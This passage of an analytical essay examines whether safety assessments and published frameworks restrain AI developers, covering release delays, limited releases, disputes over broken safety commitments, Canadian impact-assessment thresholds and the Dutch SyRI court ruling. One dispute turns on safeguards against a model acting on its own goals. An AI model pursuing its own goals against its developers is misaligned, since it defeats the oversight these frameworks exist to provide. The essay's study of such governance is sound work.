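OpenAI also postponed the release of a downloadable model that month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the model back once it was released. Researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Outsiders can't tell whether worse results would have stopped the release.

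In April 2026 Anthropic went further and offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In September it again limited access, reserving the less restricted version of its newest model for vetted customers. Anthropic's tests of the models' hacking skill gave it a reason for these limits, but no threshold in its policy required them. A limited release can also suit a company that is short of computing power or wants close relations with large customers. The tests probably influenced these decisions, but the evidence is weaker than for Opus 4, where the policy linked a result to a safeguard in advance.

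All these examples come from models that companies chose to discuss publicly. A company that abandons a dangerous model during development may never mention it, and a company that ignores a worrying result has even less reason to disclose it. The public record could therefore understate or overstate how often assessments restrain companies.

### Companies accused of breaking their promises

Several disputes have been about what a company's promise meant. In March 2025 Google released a first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling it experimental, but did not publish a model card with safety information until some weeks later. That August sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments that it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous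 checks, including by outside testers. The reply answers the charge that nobody tested the model, but people had still used it for weeks without access to the results.

xAI missed a deadline that it had set for itself. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took until August. In between, it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, denied that it had skipped tests for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card in August, so here too the public learned the results after the release.

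A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 had higher stakes, because California had by then made it illegal for large developers to break their published frameworks. OpenAI treated the model as having reached its High threshold for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

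This is close to what Selbst predicted. OpenAI wrote the rule, tested the model and then interpreted the rule when the two seemed to conflict. It may always have intended that reading, but a regulator who had approved the wording in advance could have settled the question more credibly than a company that benefited from the ambiguity.

Canadian departments have a milder form of the same conflict of interest, with much less money at stake than a developer has. They want their systems to go into service, and they choose the answers that determine whether a human must make the final decision. Selbst doubts that hiring outside assessors would remove the conflict, because the assessors would depend on the industry for work and might want a reputation for being easy to deal with.

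### Does a rule against proceeding make a difference?

A rule's effect could be hard to detect even if the rule works. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy forbade it to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. When the company could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, its filters were ready and it did not have to delay the release. The rule may have worked by giving Anthropic a reason to build the filters in time, or Anthropic might have built them anyway to protect its reputation. A release on schedule with safeguards in place is consistent with both explanations.

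Nine months after dropping its unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although meeting its threshold for automated research had not required it to. By then, Anthropic also faced European questions about incidents during its tests, had outside evaluators in its offices and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have influenced the decision.

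A better test would be a case in which a company obeyed a rule to its own disadvantage, for instance by holding back a finished model for months while a rival sold a similar one. No such case is publicly known from the years when Anthropic's promise was in force.

Canada's rules could allow a more systematic comparison. A system needs a human to make the final decision if it scores 51 per cent but not if it scores 50, although the risk is almost the same. If departments treated people differently just above and just below that threshold, the rule would be the likely cause. A cluster of scores just below it would suggest that officials were adjusting their answers to avoid the rule. There were only 22 assessments in August 2024, too few for either test.

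Courts have made a more visible difference. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from many public bodies and pick out people who might be committing welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. The ruling clearly caused this change, since the judges could forbid the system and had no stake in keeping it.
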